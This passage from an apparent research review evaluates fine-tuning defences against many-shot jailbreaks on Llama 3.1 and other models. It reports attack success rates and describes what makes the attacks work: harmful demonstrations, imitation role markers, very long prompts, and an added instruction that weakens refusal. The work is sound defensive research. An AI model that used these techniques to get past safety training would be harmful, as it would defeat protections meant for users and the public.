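To stop a few-shot attack, training only has to make the model withstand more demonstrations than the prompt contains. If training raises the number needed to break the model from ten to a hundred, a prompt with ten no longer works.

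Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result on Llama 3.1 8B, flattening the curve by fine-tuning all of the model's layers on about 4,000 examples. Some examples were attack prompts that ended in an appropriate reply. These prompts contained either 8 to 49 harmful demonstrations or up to 65 demonstrations of an assistant insulting the user. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a small set of number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's general abilities.

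The invented exchanges used the model's real role markers in half of the attack prompts and imitations in the other half. The model was trained to produce only the final, appropriate reply, not the harmful answers in the prompt.

The table shows the share of inappropriate replies, averaged over two language models that acted as judges. The attacks in these tests used the real markers.

| Test set | 4 demonstrations, before | 4 demonstrations, after | Longest prompt, before | Longest prompt, after |
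|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 6% | 3% | 45% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 7% | 0% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 3% | 8% | 22% | 4% |
| Insults, same source as training | 42% | 2% | 97% | 2% |

The training nearly eliminated successful attacks with the longest prompts (48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third source), even when the requests came from sources not used in training. With four demonstrations, the original model already refused most harmful requests, so there was little room for improvement. The increase from 3% to 8% on the third source is not statistically significant.

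Results measured by negative log-likelihood were similar. After the training, adding demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of the four test sets. On the first set, the likelihood still rose with more demonstrations, but more slowly than before.

**Why the two studies disagree.** Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers in their training data. They report that without these markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Varied formats plausibly help because a model that always sees the attack in one layout can learn to recognize the layout instead of the attack.

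Prompt length may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to ten demonstrations and tested on prompts with up to three times as many, so they measured whether resistance extends to prompts longer than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations and tested on up to 48, so their model had already seen prompts of nearly every length in the test. Their study shows that training can flatten the curve within the range it covers, but not that the curve stays flat beyond that range, which was the original question.

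From the slope that remained on the first test set, they estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. They present this as reassuring because it is four times the 8,192-token context window they give for Llama 3.1 8B. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a prompt with 256 demonstrations would fit. If the projection is right, the training only raised the number of demonstrations the attack needs for those requests, much as Anil and colleagues found.

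The natural test would be to run the fine-tuned model on prompts with several hundred demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that if it failed, training on longer attacks might be enough to fix it. That would be expensive but feasible for a developer, since the training attacks would never need to be longer than the longest prompt the model accepts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar approach on a larger scale. Meta trained its models on examples of safe responses to prompts containing unsafe demonstrations, and claims that this neutralizes attacks with as many as 256 demonstrations. Meta also tested the model with and without Llama Guard, its separate safety classifier, so the claimed resistance doesn't depend on the classifier.

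The claim is hard to reconcile with other researchers' results for Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to the family this report describes. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, the original model gave inappropriate replies to 45% of one set of harmful requests when shown 48 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues measured a 63.5% attack success rate against it on HarmBench. In Dai and Patel's experiment, it responded to as few as four demonstrations.

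Both could be right. The mitigation may work better in the larger Llama 3.1 models, which go up to 405 billion parameters, than in the 8-billion-parameter model that outsiders prefer because it is cheap to run. The demonstrations Meta used may also have resembled Meta's training data more closely than other people's did. The claim shouldn't be taken as established for the small model until someone runs the same prompts on several sizes of Llama 3.1.

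### What the training costs

Ackerman and Panickssery found little sign of the damage to in-context learning that Anil and colleagues had feared. They gave the model 1 to 64 examples of turning a string of ones and zeros into a string of words for odd and even. The prompt contained no instructions, so the model could learn the task only from the examples. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original.

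This result is encouraging but narrow. The training data included number-sequence puzzles to protect the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and the test used a broadly similar task. People use few-shot prompts for many other purposes, such as imitating a writing style or sorting customer complaints, and a model trained to resist patterns in its prompt might do worse at some of those.

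Fine-tuning left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is a change within the margin of error. The model refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it still refused the ones that were actually harmful.

The only clear loss was in style. When two language models compared replies in long, friendly conversations, they preferred the original model's reply 52–59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18–23%, and had no preference in the rest. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to correct this.

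They also tried two other defences. The first added directions to the model's activations to help it distinguish its own text from the user's, but this either had no effect on the attack or disrupted both the attack and normal use of the prompt. The second trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful answers as well as its own refusal. This flattened the curve very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

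In Chen and colleagues' comparison, broader safety training gave weaker protection and led to more refusals of harmless requests. They tested two published methods, MTSA and MUSE, that fine-tune a model to stay safe over several turns of conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of harmful demonstrations on HarmBench fell from 63.5% to 28.0% with MTSA and 25.0% with MUSE. MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 9% to 28% in one test and from 8% to 17% in another. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so an independent comparison would be useful.

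### Attacks that the training does not cover

In tests of Llama and Qwen models, Kim and colleagues found that the length of the prompt affected the attack's success rate more than the harmfulness of the examples did. They question the premise of training on harmful examples, which is that the harmful content makes the attack work, and conclude that such training may not be enough.

Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict Dai and Patel, who found that benign demonstrations made Llama 3.1 8B comply less. But Kim and colleagues' main experiments added an instruction meant to weaken the model's refusals, so the examples did not have to overcome the safety training on their own. With an ordinary, safe instruction, the same models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length. A long prompt may therefore weaken refusal in general and let another jailbreak succeed, while harmful demonstrations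 push the model towards compliance directly.

If so, a developer has two problems. Training like Ackerman and Panickssery's addresses the pattern of harmful answers, but it might not help a model that becomes less reliable whenever its prompt is very long. The second problem matters less for few-shot attacks, because their prompts are short.

The cause of GPT-OSS-20B's resistance is still unknown. Dai and Patel guess from the model's behaviour that OpenAI trained it on many-shot attacks but not on mixtures of harmful and benign demonstrations, which would explain why benign ones slightly raised its compliance. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps might interrupt the pattern set by the demonstrations even without any training aimed at the attack. Intermediate versions like those of OLMo would help to separate the two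 explanations, as would a test with the reasoning cut short, which anyone can run because the weights are public.
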